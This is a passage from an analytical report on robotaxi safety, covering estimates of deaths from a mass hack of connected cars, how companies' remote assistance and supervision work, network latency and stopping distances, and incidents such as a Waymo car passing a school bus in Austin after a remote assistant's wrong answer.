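Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch* (2019) gives the most explicit estimate of harm from dangerous driving, but for ordinary connected cars with human drivers. The Jakarta Post's *New cars vulnerable to hacks that could leave thousands dead* (2019) describes Consumer Watchdog as a consumer advocacy group. In the *Kill Switch* scenario, an attacker spreads malware over weeks or months, then disables the brakes and airbags at 4 p.m. Pacific time on a weekday, when American traffic is at its peak.

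| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cars exposed | 3 million | One year's American sales by a top carmaker |
| Share infected | 80% | Assumption |
| Share on the road | 7% | Peak traffic of about 19 million vehicles nationwide |
| Share of those that crash | 80% | Assumption |
| Deaths per crash | 1 in 200 | American average for ordinary accidents |

Multiplying the first four inputs gives about 134,000 crashes. At one death per 200 crashes, about 670 people would die, or one for every 4,500 exposed cars. Consumer Watchdog then raises the rate to one death per 1,000 exposed cars, which gives its headline figure of 3,000 deaths. Its reasons are that the airbags would not work, the attacker would try to do as much damage as possible, and the emergency services might be overwhelmed. These reasons are sensible, but the size of the increase is a guess, and the increase accounts for more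 than three-quarters of the deaths.

Nobody has carried out such an attack, so the infection and crash shares also have no empirical support. Some drivers would stop safely by coasting or using the parking brake, and rush-hour traffic is often slow. If the attacker infected 40% of the cars and 20% of those on the road crashed, the same method would give 84 deaths before any increase for malice. The number of exposed cars is easier to defend, since the 2015 Jeep flaw led to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles.

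Consumer Watchdog, which campaigns on the issue, wrote the report with anonymous industry engineers and used it to demand a switch that disconnects a car from the internet, so a frightening number helped its case. But it published its arithmetic, and anyone can redo the calculation with different inputs.

The estimate is different for robotaxis because far more than 7% of a fleet is on the road at rush hour. If 80% of Waymo's planned 20,000 cars were driving, and the two 80% assumptions still held, there would be about 10,000 crashes. At one death in 200 crashes, about 50 people would die. At Consumer Watchdog's higher rate, which works out to one death in 45 crashes, about 230 would die. Neither figure is a forecast, and an attacker who could steer the cars might kill more people because he would not depend on chance collisions.

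### Why nobody can calculate the expected harm

The expected harm from an attack is its probability multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The death toll in the Consumer Watchdog scenario ranges from 84 to 3,000 depending on the assumptions, and the probability is even less certain.

Insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, but no hack of a robotaxi fleet has been publicly confirmed. That record sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. Suppose the world's fleets had operated for a combined 30 years, counting each fleet separately, without a mass attack. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of an attack could still be as high as about 10% per fleet per year. It could also be close to zero. Past years are also a poor guide because fleets become more attractive targets as they grow.

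Statements from officials and the industry do not fill the gap. Consumer Watchdog lists a 2016 public warning from the FBI about attacks on connected cars, and quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, calling a fleet-wide hack one of the biggest risks for autonomous vehicles. It also quotes investor reports for 2018 in which Daimler raised its information-technology risk from medium to high and BMW rated its own as high. Those ratings are weak evidence about deadly attacks because they also cover stolen data and failures of office systems.

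Even within *Kill Switch*, security specialists disagree about how likely a damaging hack is. The main text cites experts who consider one inevitable without better security. In an appendix, engineers explain that most hackers want money, so an attack meant to cause crashes would mainly interest terrorists and hostile states. They compare precautions to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. This is a fair argument for cheap precautions, but it doesn't show how much an expensive one is worth. The researchers who modeled Manhattan took no position on likelihood and stressed that they were not cybersecurity experts.

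### Average safety and the rare disaster

Supporters of automation can argue that ordinary crashes kill people every day, while a mass attack has not happened. Robotaxis that prevent enough of these deaths could save lives overall even if an attack eventually succeeds.

A mass attack could cancel the safety benefit of self-driving vehicles, depending on how often such attacks happened and how many people they killed. If 20,000 robotaxis each drove 125 miles a day, they would cover about 910 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 11 deaths over that distance, at roughly the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with half that rate would save five or six lives a year. An attack that killed 230 people would outweigh that benefit if it happened more often than about once in 42 years, a 2.4% chance each year. For an attack that killed 50, the break-even rate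 would be about once in nine years. Nobody knows whether the real probability of either attack is above or below its break-even rate.

Even in normal operation, the death rate for self-driving vehicles is uncertain. Waymo (2026) reported over 200 million fully autonomous miles by February. Human drivers would average only two or three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison of fatal crashes. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence on them is better.

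An average based on quiet years also leaves out the disaster. In the example, the fleet could look twice as safe as human drivers for decades before the attack. The deaths would then come all at once. Hospitals could not treat everyone, and the company's insurance might not cover the claims. The government would probably take every robotaxi off the road, including other companies', and the lives they had been saving each year would be lost too. China stopped issuing new licences after the Wuhan stoppage, even though police reported no injuries.

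Replacing robotaxis with human-driven cars would not remove the risk of a mass attack, because the cars in Consumer Watchdog's scenario have human drivers. It is more useful to compare fleets by how well their internal barriers stop a break-in from spreading. Vivek and colleagues calculated that if 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected cars, a break-in at one of them would have less than a 10% chance of splitting Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts.

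Splitting the backend would limit deaths from dangerous driving, just as it limits the size of an outage. On the higher assumption, a break-in to one of ten fully separate systems would kill about 23 people instead of 230, although an attacker would have ten systems to search for a weakness.

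## The case for remote supervision and how it is built

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat, so anyone who wants to correct it usually has to do so remotely. The argument that remote supervision can prevent fatal errors has four steps, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold.

- Some dangerous errors escape the car's own checks. Supervision is worth paying for only if this happens often enough to matter. The Cruise collision and Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes prove that such errors occur, but not how common they are.
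- A person or a second system outside the car may notice the error. The observer needs a good enough view, has to be paying attention at that moment, and must not make the same mistake as the car.
- A timely stop or correction prevents the harm. This requires enough time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm itself, and a stop that is safer than letting the car continue.
- One supervisor can serve many cars. Problems therefore have to be rare, and they have to happen mostly at different times.

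The claim that one remote supervisor can serve many cars matters mainly because of cost. A company that assigned one supervisor to each car would save little compared with paying a driver.

Suppose 100 dangerous errors escape a fleet's onboard checks. If remote staff notice 60 of them, act in time in half of those cases, and get the car to do the right thing nine times out of ten, they prevent 27. If the company gives each person more cars to watch and the staff notice only 20 errors, they prevent 9, with the other rates unchanged. These figures are invented, but the benefit shrinks quickly when every step fails some of the time. The harm done by mistaken stops and bad advice also has to be subtracted from the benefit.

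In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) doubt that remote staff can simply replace a safety driver in the car. Their review finds that remote supervision is a different task, with delayed communication and divided attention. They would rather ask which remote jobs are suitable for people than whether the technology works.

### Assistance when the car requests it

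In the most common design in the United States, the vehicle requests help from a person. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes this design in Aurora's driverless trucks. When a truck's ADS meets something like an unusual road closure, it alerts a remote specialist, who replies with information or advice. The truck acts on the advice only if the ADS can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

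Motional's robotaxis also send a proposed plan with the request. The remote agent can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pickup area. The ADS checks its surroundings again when it carries out the manoeuvre, and does not proceed if it detects an object in the way.

Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent with the right training. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, agents answer within seconds on average, and the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. In one example, an agent suggested a route around an obstacle, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

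The ADS, or the software that receives its messages, must verify that a command came from an authorised person and is still current. May Mobility's controls, for instance, block expired commands. The ADS then compares the suggested movement with what its sensors detect.

This comparison works well for a cyclist in the path, but much less well when the car has requested a fact that its software could not determine. In January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, though nobody reported an injury. The software would not have needed an answer if it had been sure of the light's colour, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong one. The robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin on a remote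 assistant's advice failed in a similar way.

All seven companies nevertheless assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites the school bus case as a reason to doubt them. The companies can fairly claim that the ADS rejects some bad advice, but have not shown that it rejects all of it.

### Continuous watching by people or software

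A person who watches a car continuously can intervene without waiting for a request. Suppose a car is about to drive between cones into a closed freeway lane, and its software has not recognised the closure. The car sends live video and data on its speed and position to a control centre. A supervisor there sees that the car is on the wrong side of the cones and sends a command to stop or change course. The car checks that the command is genuine and carries it out.

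A remote supervisor can catch an error that the car has missed, but only by looking at the right images at the right moment. On most trips nothing goes wrong, which makes it hard to stay alert. The French Ministry for Transportation's paper on remote operation, *Automated road transport systems* (2024), treats watching ordinary traffic as support for an intervention, because the supervisor has not yet acted on the vehicle. It also reports that companies did not consider such monitoring ready for use at the time.

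The ministry points out that if the supervisor and the ADS share a camera, zooming in on an object or turning the camera towards it changes the images the ADS needs for driving. It suggests allowing such adjustments only when the ADS is not manoeuvring, or giving the supervisor separate cameras. Separate cameras cost more, but the supervisor can still see if the ADS's cameras fail.

Software on the backend can do some of the monitoring by checking data from every car and alerting a person when something looks wrong. It can easily detect that a car has stood still for too long or that 20 cars have stopped within a minute. Dangerous driving is harder to detect, because a car may have a normal speed and no fault codes even when its software has chosen the wrong action with high confidence.

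The second system therefore needs information that the car lacks or does not use. The backend can compare each car's position with a highway agency's list of closed lanes and raise an alarm even when the car has misread the cones. If it examines only the car's own list of objects, it repeats the car's mistake. The agency's list may be out of date, so a supervisor would still have to look at some false alarms.

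Fleet monitoring may protect later cars better than the first to meet a hazard. Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones in Phoenix five times in one day. If an alarm after the first entry had led the company to keep its other cars off the affected ramp or freeway, some of the later entries might not have happened.

An alarm also helps only if the car does not make things worse while it waits for an operator. Waymo told Markey that collision alerts are designed to reach its operators in about 100 milliseconds, but that a car that detects a collision is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Waymo did not explain in its letter how its cars check that nobody is trapped underneath before they move, as the pedestrian was in the Cruise collision.

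### Stopping or driving the car from a distance

A remote stop command is the simplest correction. A supervisor or an automated monitor detects a danger and orders the car to stop, and the ADS does the braking. The French ministry accepts that a remote operator's order may override the ADS's decision while the ADS still performs the whole driving task. The ministry also gives the example of ordering a car to turn off its route to avoid a hazard ahead. At 30 to 50 km/h, ten seconds' warning is roughly 100 metres of road.

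Only Motional, of the seven companies, told Markey plainly that its agents may direct a car to a safe stop. It limits this to circumstances such as an emergency scene or an unusual road condition. Other companies may have a similar command that they didn't mention.

The car should probably check an order to stop differently from advice to proceed. Letting the ADS refuse to proceed protects people from a remote person's mistake. But if it can refuse to stop because it has detected no danger, the order may fail in exactly the cases it exists for. It is better to let the ADS decide how hard to brake and whether to move to the shoulder first, but not whether to stop. The car must then strictly verify who sent the order, because a forged one could halt a whole fleet.

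In remote driving, a person drives the car using live video, and the car's computers can still limit speed or reject a command when the connection is poor. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes remote operation as a possible fallback when an automated driving system reaches its limits. American robotaxi companies mostly reserve direct control for cars that are already stuck.

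Tesla told Markey that its operators can take direct control only after trying every other option. The car must be moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less when they take over, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary first. Its systems also limit acceleration and check the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla says it allows direct control so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or emergency workers.

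Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Neither tool could correct a car that was about to hit someone at 40 mph. Remote driving also introduces its own errors. In Austin in July 2025, the safety monitor in a Tesla requested help from a remote operator. The operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A second Tesla crashed in the city under remote control in January 2026.

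Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third crash, in May, in which a remote operator helping a Model Y leave a dead-end street drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from these cases, because the company has not published how often its staff drive cars remotely. The cases do show that collisions still happen under a low speed limit, though with less force.

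### Errors that the car has not detected

Reactive assistance starts when the car detects a problem or cannot work out what to do, so it does not cover errors that the car misses. The argument for supervision starts with these errors. If the car's software wrongly classifies a closed lane as open, the car will not request help, and even a well-trained agent in the control centre will not see the scene.

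Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a group of vehicles. It also told Markey that help requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time, which is the job of the ADS. Tesla's agents likewise connect to a car only when its software assigns them a help request. Zoox's remote staff monitor the fleet, but the company says they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request.

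Even a reactive system will occasionally catch an error that the vehicle missed, but only by luck, so companies can't rely on it. A passenger, if there is one, may notice that the car is going the wrong way and call for help. An agent who connects to answer a question about a delivery van may spot a child behind it.

Some research on remote assistance also starts with a car that has reached a known limit. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), participants guided one to four vehicles through roadworks, where the vehicles' operational design domain could end. Such studies can show which controls help a person guide a car that has requested help, but not whether the person would have noticed a car that failed to request it.

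Koopman points out that reactive assistance works only if the car recognises that it needs help. The car must also wait for the answer, which the Cruise car did not do.

### The proactive scheme from North Carolina State University

Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and three colleagues have proposed a different approach. According to NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers Who Operate ‘Driverless’ Cars*, they want to solve three connected problems. Remote operators get bored when little happens and overloaded when they have too many cars, and either condition slows their response when a car gets into difficulty on a busy road.

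Under their proactive scheme, operators would receive more information about what each car's system is doing and monitor the cars more closely. They could then anticipate a problem and prepare for it before an alert. Feng expects them to respond faster and make fewer bad decisions because they would already understand the situation. This is plausible because, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a remote operator has limited prior awareness of the scene and is likely to need longer to build a picture of it.

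The researchers based the scheme on earlier studies of alertness, situation awareness, ordinary drivers and drivers of partly automated cars. They had not tested it when the university announced it in March 2026, so there are no results yet to show that proactive operators would catch more errors. Feng said the next step was to test it, ideally with operators overseeing several vehicles in a simulator or another controlled setting.

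The scheme could also solve one problem but worsen another, because closer monitoring takes more attention. Feng herself notes that operators already do much worse with four vehicles than with two. She also warns against giving one operator two cars that are close together, since the same erratic driver could endanger both. Extra information might keep operators alert, or it might distract them from the road.

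A useful test would include errors that produce no alert. If the simulated cars always give an alert before something goes wrong, the experiment can measure whether operators respond faster, but not whether they notice problems the car has failed to detect. The test should also count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who stops the car at every doubtful moment would catch nearly every error but make the service useless.

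### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The companies' letters give the most detailed public account of what remote staff in the United States do. The table shows how much these staff can influence a vehicle's movement.

| Company | What remote staff do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths, check the cabin and handle the aftermath of collisions | A 2 mph tool for reaching the shoulder |
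| Tesla | Talk to riders, give advice, change the path or destination, move the car a short distance and restart its systems | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess scenes and suggest paths | None |
| Aurora | Give information and advice to driverless trucks | None |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest other paths and direct a car to a safe stop | None |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | None |
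| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual situations | None |

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests was unimportant because the ADS resolves most of them itself. May Mobility said companies have no standard way of measuring interventions, so the numbers could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

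May Mobility has a point, because a request, an answer and a change of route are three different events. But that is a reason to define them and publish a separate count for each. A company could report its fleet's counts per 1,000 miles without revealing how the software works.

The figures Waymo did provide set only a loose upper limit on how often its cars ask for help. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour, with about 70 agents on duty. If every agent were always busy and spent 30 seconds on each request, together they could answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles of driving. The true rate is surely lower, but these figures are consistent with one request every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

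Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved help with unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. Its cars have probably become better at getting round such obstacles. But the share would also fall if other kinds of request increased, so it does not show that the cars need less help overall.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, while May Mobility and Zoox referred him to the reports that companies file with NHTSA. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of March 26, 2026, although both Austin crashes under remote control had already happened.

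### Backup and responsibility

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure they have a backup in a catastrophic failure. She said this after the December 2025 San Francisco blackout, the Cyprus Mail reported. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but slow replies to the cars' requests for confirmation added to the congestion. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, also warns in Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) that communication delays or a stressed operator could put lives at risk.

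The companies already have some backup. Waymo has four remote centres, two of them abroad, and if one fails, its work moves automatically to another. Zoox can transfer requests between centres, call in more staff or make fewer cars available. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) recommends that every operations centre have a continuity plan covering alternative sites, staffing and cyberattacks.

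A second site would help if a fire or a power cut closed the first. In San Francisco, however, the problem was too many requests at once, which calls for either spare staff or cars that need less help. Waymo chose to reduce the requests by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed signals more decisively. This should shorten queues, but it also removes some human checks at those junctions.

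Koopman and Cummings both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to prove they can handle large-scale failures. The blackout is a good argument for this, since a large fleet can overwhelm its staff in a way a small one cannot.

Koopman is also concerned about who is responsible for mistakes made remotely. An assistant may have to judge whether a shape in a crosswalk is a person, or whether a car can safely move after hitting someone, though companies stress that their assistants only advise and that the ADS remains responsible. Koopman thinks whether the decision can hurt people matters more than whether the assistant has a steering wheel. He wants states to require driving licences, training records and logs that identify the person behind each decision, and to hold the manufacturer primarily responsible when a remote person was not fully driving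 the car.

Koopman's later post *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* divides remote staff into six roles, each with its own part in safety: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. An assistant who tells a car that a traffic light is green would presumably be a decider. This division is more useful than a simple one between driving and advising because it allows different training for a person who reboots a computer and one who clears a car to enter a junction.

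### The companies' defence and the crash record

The companies reply that the ADS drives safely without advice. Zoox told Markey that its system can do the whole driving task and reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, so its staff never have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. Waymo had TÜV SÜD audit its remote programme in 2025. The auditor spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Koopman thinks that guidance needs a lot of work. An audit of procedures also does not measure how many harmful errors the staff prevent.

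If remote staff have no part in avoiding crashes, as the companies say, a company cannot count them in its safety argument as protection against a fatal error. Counting them would make their training, equipment and workload safety matters.

The best evidence for the companies is Waymo's crash record. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Fortune (2026) gives 91% for the same distance, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. However, Waymo's letter cites no peer-reviewed study for its figure, and the result depends on how the company estimated the human crash rate.

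Remote assistance was available throughout those miles, so the record doesn't measure how safe the cars would have been without it. Since Waymo's agents do not watch the road continuously, the low crash rate is probably due mostly to the ADS. The figures suggest that a company can achieve a low crash rate without people watching continuously, at least in the places and conditions where Waymo has driven.

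They do not show how many of the remaining crashes a watchful person could have prevented. To find out, a company would have to review its serious crashes and near misses and compare when the danger first became visible in the live images with the last moment a command could have helped. None of the seven companies included such a review in its letter.

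## Whether a remote person can stop a fatal error in time

The last moment a remote command can help depends on the car's speed and on a chain of delays. Suppose a supervisor is watching live video from a robotaxi whose software has failed to recognise a hazard in its lane. The car compresses the camera images and sends them over the mobile network to the supervisor's screen. The supervisor notices the hazard, realises that the car is not reacting, and presses a stop button. The command travels back to the car, which has kept moving throughout and checks the command before it starts to brake.

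### The time budget

The distance the car covers between the first camera image of the hazard and a complete stop is:

d = v(t_network + t_human) + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, t_network is the time the video and the command spend in transit, t_human is the time the supervisor takes to notice and decide, and a is the braking rate. The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes come on, and the second is the braking distance.

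If the network round trip takes 0.5 seconds, the remote person takes 1.5 seconds to respond and the car brakes firmly at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 44 metres to stop, 28 before it starts to brake and 16 while braking. At 105 km/h, a normal speed on an American freeway, it needs 129 metres, 58 before it starts to brake and 71 while braking.

An onboard emergency brake does not have to wait for the network or a person. The table uses an assumed response time of 0.3 seconds for the brake, and also shows what happens when the supervisor needs longer to understand the scene.

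| What triggers the braking | Delay before braking | Stopping distance at 50 km/h | Stopping distance at 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard emergency brake | 0.3 s | 20 m | 80 m |
| Remote person who responds in 1.5 s | 2 s | 44 m | 129 m |
| Remote person who responds in 5 s | 5.5 s | 92 m | 231 m |
| Remote person who responds in 10 s | 10.5 s | 162 m | 377 m |

At 50 km/h, the onboard brake would stop the car in 20 metres, whereas a car braked remotely would travel 28 metres before it began to slow. At 105 km/h, a car braked remotely would still be doing 88 km/h at the point where the onboard brake would have stopped it.

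The supervisor's response time accounts for most of the delay. A network with no latency would shorten the stopping distance by only 7 metres at 50 km/h. A response time of 1.5 seconds is already optimistic, because it applies to a supervisor who is watching the right car at the right moment and has no doubt about what to do.

The example also assumes that the car can brake hard without being hit from behind. If it brakes at 3 m/s² to give following drivers more time, it needs 60 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 200 metres from 105 km/h.

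A late command can still reduce the harm. If a hazard first appears 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 105 km/h, a supervisor who responds in 1.5 seconds cannot prevent the collision. But the car would hit the hazard at about 67 km/h, with roughly 40% of its original kinetic energy.

### Which errors leave enough time

The minimum warning time a remote person needs is the stopping distance divided by the speed. In the basic example, this is 3.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.4 seconds at 105 km/h.

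A child who runs into the road leaves much less time to react. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a pupil near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). A car braking at 6 m/s² loses that much speed in about 0.8 seconds, and a remote person would still have been looking at the first images by then.

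The child had minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Both actions were useful, but they came after the collision and could not have prevented it.

Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so the danger was visible well before the child was. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave around schools at drop-off time. Remote staff had minutes to decide that morning and could have told cars to slow down or avoid the street.

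A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 falls between the two extremes. An Uber test car travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h) killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Its sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, but its software determined that the car needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before impact. With the delays in the basic example, a remote person would have needed 3.6 seconds' warning to stop the car. They would have had about 2.4 seconds to spare if they could see her as soon as the sensors detected her, but in the dark a camera might well have shown her later.

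Some errors unfold slowly enough for a remote person to help. If a car at 105 km/h enters a closed freeway lane 500 metres before a road crew, it will reach the workers in about 17 seconds. Even a supervisor who takes 10 seconds to understand the scene could stop it with more than 100 metres to spare. A supervisor may also have time to stop a car heading for a flooded road at low speed. But in each case a person or another system has to notice the error, because the car will not send a request for help.

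A slow error can also speed up without warning. After the Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, it stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it began to drag her. Remote staff connected within five seconds, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. A stop order sent as soon as they connected, with the same two-second delay, would have ended the dragging less than two seconds sooner. Keeping a car still after a collision until a person has checked around it removes the time limit.

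### The delays that companies report

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst latency. A dash in the table means the office published no figure.

| Company | Average, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
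| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip is 0.5 seconds for Waymo's overseas staff, as in the basic example, and would be one second in May Mobility's worst case. The extra half second would add 7 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 15 metres at 105 km/h. The two companies' figures may not be directly comparable, because one could include the time needed to process and display the video while the other measured only the network delay.

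Waymo argued that network infrastructure affects latency more than distance does, and Markey's office replied that the company's own figures undermine this. Both have a point. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. The Philippines, where some Waymo staff work, is about 8,000 kilometres further from San Francisco than Michigan is, so distance alone adds at least 40 milliseconds each way. Indirect cable routes and equipment probably account for much of the other 60 milliseconds.

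An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for most of Waymo's remote work, because its agents take seconds to answer and a stationary car can wait. The delay matters far more when a person is steering remotely.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at a latency of only 300 milliseconds. The figure comes from *Teleoperation*, a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues in which 28 people drove through several scenarios in a simulator with different delays. At about 300 milliseconds the participants already drove worse, and their confidence in remote driving fell during the study. A varying delay did not consistently make their driving worse than a steady one.

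A small simulator study cannot establish a safe limit for real traffic. Because the study tested remote driving, it also provides no threshold for remote assistance, and Markey's office found no research or federal standard that does.

Network delays can be much shorter than those the companies reported. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (Krecht, Budai and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in Hungary in which a person drove a car over 5G from about 150 kilometres away. The average network round trip took about 30 milliseconds, or about 120 including delays in the software and the car's controls. Besides the video, the driver saw the car's lidar data, speed and steering angle.

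The remote stop at 50 km/h would take 39 metres with a delay of 120 milliseconds, compared with 44 metres with a delay of 500. The researchers considered the shorter delay satisfactory for ordinary urban speeds. But they gave only averages, and they used a private campus network, whereas a robotaxi usually shares a public network with thousands of phones.

### Why an average hides a dropout

Suppose a connection has a steady delay of 150 milliseconds for an hour, apart from one four-second interruption. If messages sent during the interruption arrive when the connection returns, they wait an extra two seconds on average, but the average delay for the whole hour rises only to about 152 milliseconds. If those messages are lost and the company averages only the messages that arrived, the average stays at 150. During the four seconds, a car travels 56 metres at 50 km/h, or 117 metres at 105 km/h.

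Interruptions also tend to cluster. A tunnel or a row of tall buildings can weaken the signal at the same spot every day, and a large crowd can overload the network when the streets are full of pedestrians. Companies should therefore publish how often the delay exceeds a set limit, such as half a second, and how long the longest interruptions last. Those figures would be much more useful than an average for deciding where a remote person can drive a car.

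Buying service from two mobile operators helps less than it seems to. Koopman's *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022) points out that both may use the same mast or the same bundle of fibre-optic cables.

Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. They are particularly concerned about a common use of remote driving, guiding a car through roadworks that its ADS cannot handle. If the connection fails halfway through, the remote driver loses control while the car is in conditions its ADS was not designed for. The car could hit a worker or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

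They propose allowing remote driving only where the car can make a suitable emergency stop without the connection, using a separate system built for that purpose. This is a better rule than a latency limit because it still protects people when the network fails. It also means remote driving cannot replace a reliable onboard fallback. Several of the companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. But a car that needed remote help because it could not interpret its surroundings may not find a safe place to stop.

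### Staying alert and understanding the scene

The safety driver in the Uber car could see the road directly and brake without relying on a network, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

Psychologists call the ability to stay alert for rare events vigilance. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour, even though one came every few minutes on average.

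Dangerous errors by a good ADS are far rarer. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles the car makes one that it doesn't detect. A supervisor who watched one car averaging 15 mph for 2,000 hours a year would see 30,000 miles of driving, and about one such error every three years. Nobody should expect the supervisor to respond to such a rare error in 1.5 seconds.

Shorter shifts and more breaks would probably help supervisors stay alert. A company could also insert simulated hazards into the video, as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. This would give supervisors practice and let the company measure how many hazards they miss. The system would have to intercept the resulting stop commands so that cars don't brake for simulated hazards.

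Even an alert supervisor may need time to build situation awareness, which involves noticing what is in a scene, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver in the car builds it continuously. If a cyclist disappears behind a van, the driver expects her to come out on the other side, but a remote supervisor who connects a moment later sees only the van.

Koopman lists other information the remote person may lack, such as the sound of a siren, the feel of the road, or the vibration after a tyre bursts. More screens can widen the view, but they also give the person more to search. An object list from the ADS can speed up the search, but a supervisor who relies on it may overlook a pedestrian the software has missed.

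Koopman therefore prefers a car with a tested fallback to one that depends on a remote person. Until a company has shown that its fallback works, he wants a human safety supervisor to watch continuously. During testing, relying on the car to ask for help would be circular, because it assumes the car already recognises situations it has not learned to handle. His position makes sense as a temporary precaution, but the human supervisor can have the same lapses of attention.

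### The school bus in Austin

A remote person with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision. The clearest example occurred in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes it in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is based largely on video.

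At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car, coming the other way in the left through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle went past on its right.

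A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and no crash occurred.

The ADS had correctly stopped for the bus, but the assistant's answer led it to drive past. The car was stationary and could have waited for as long as the bus did. Network delay is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car passed. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence. The company lets its overseas staff work with a local licence, but this assistant was in Michigan and presumably had an American one.

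The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant may have seen the lights between flashes, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. The video image may also have been poor, or the assistant may have been careless.

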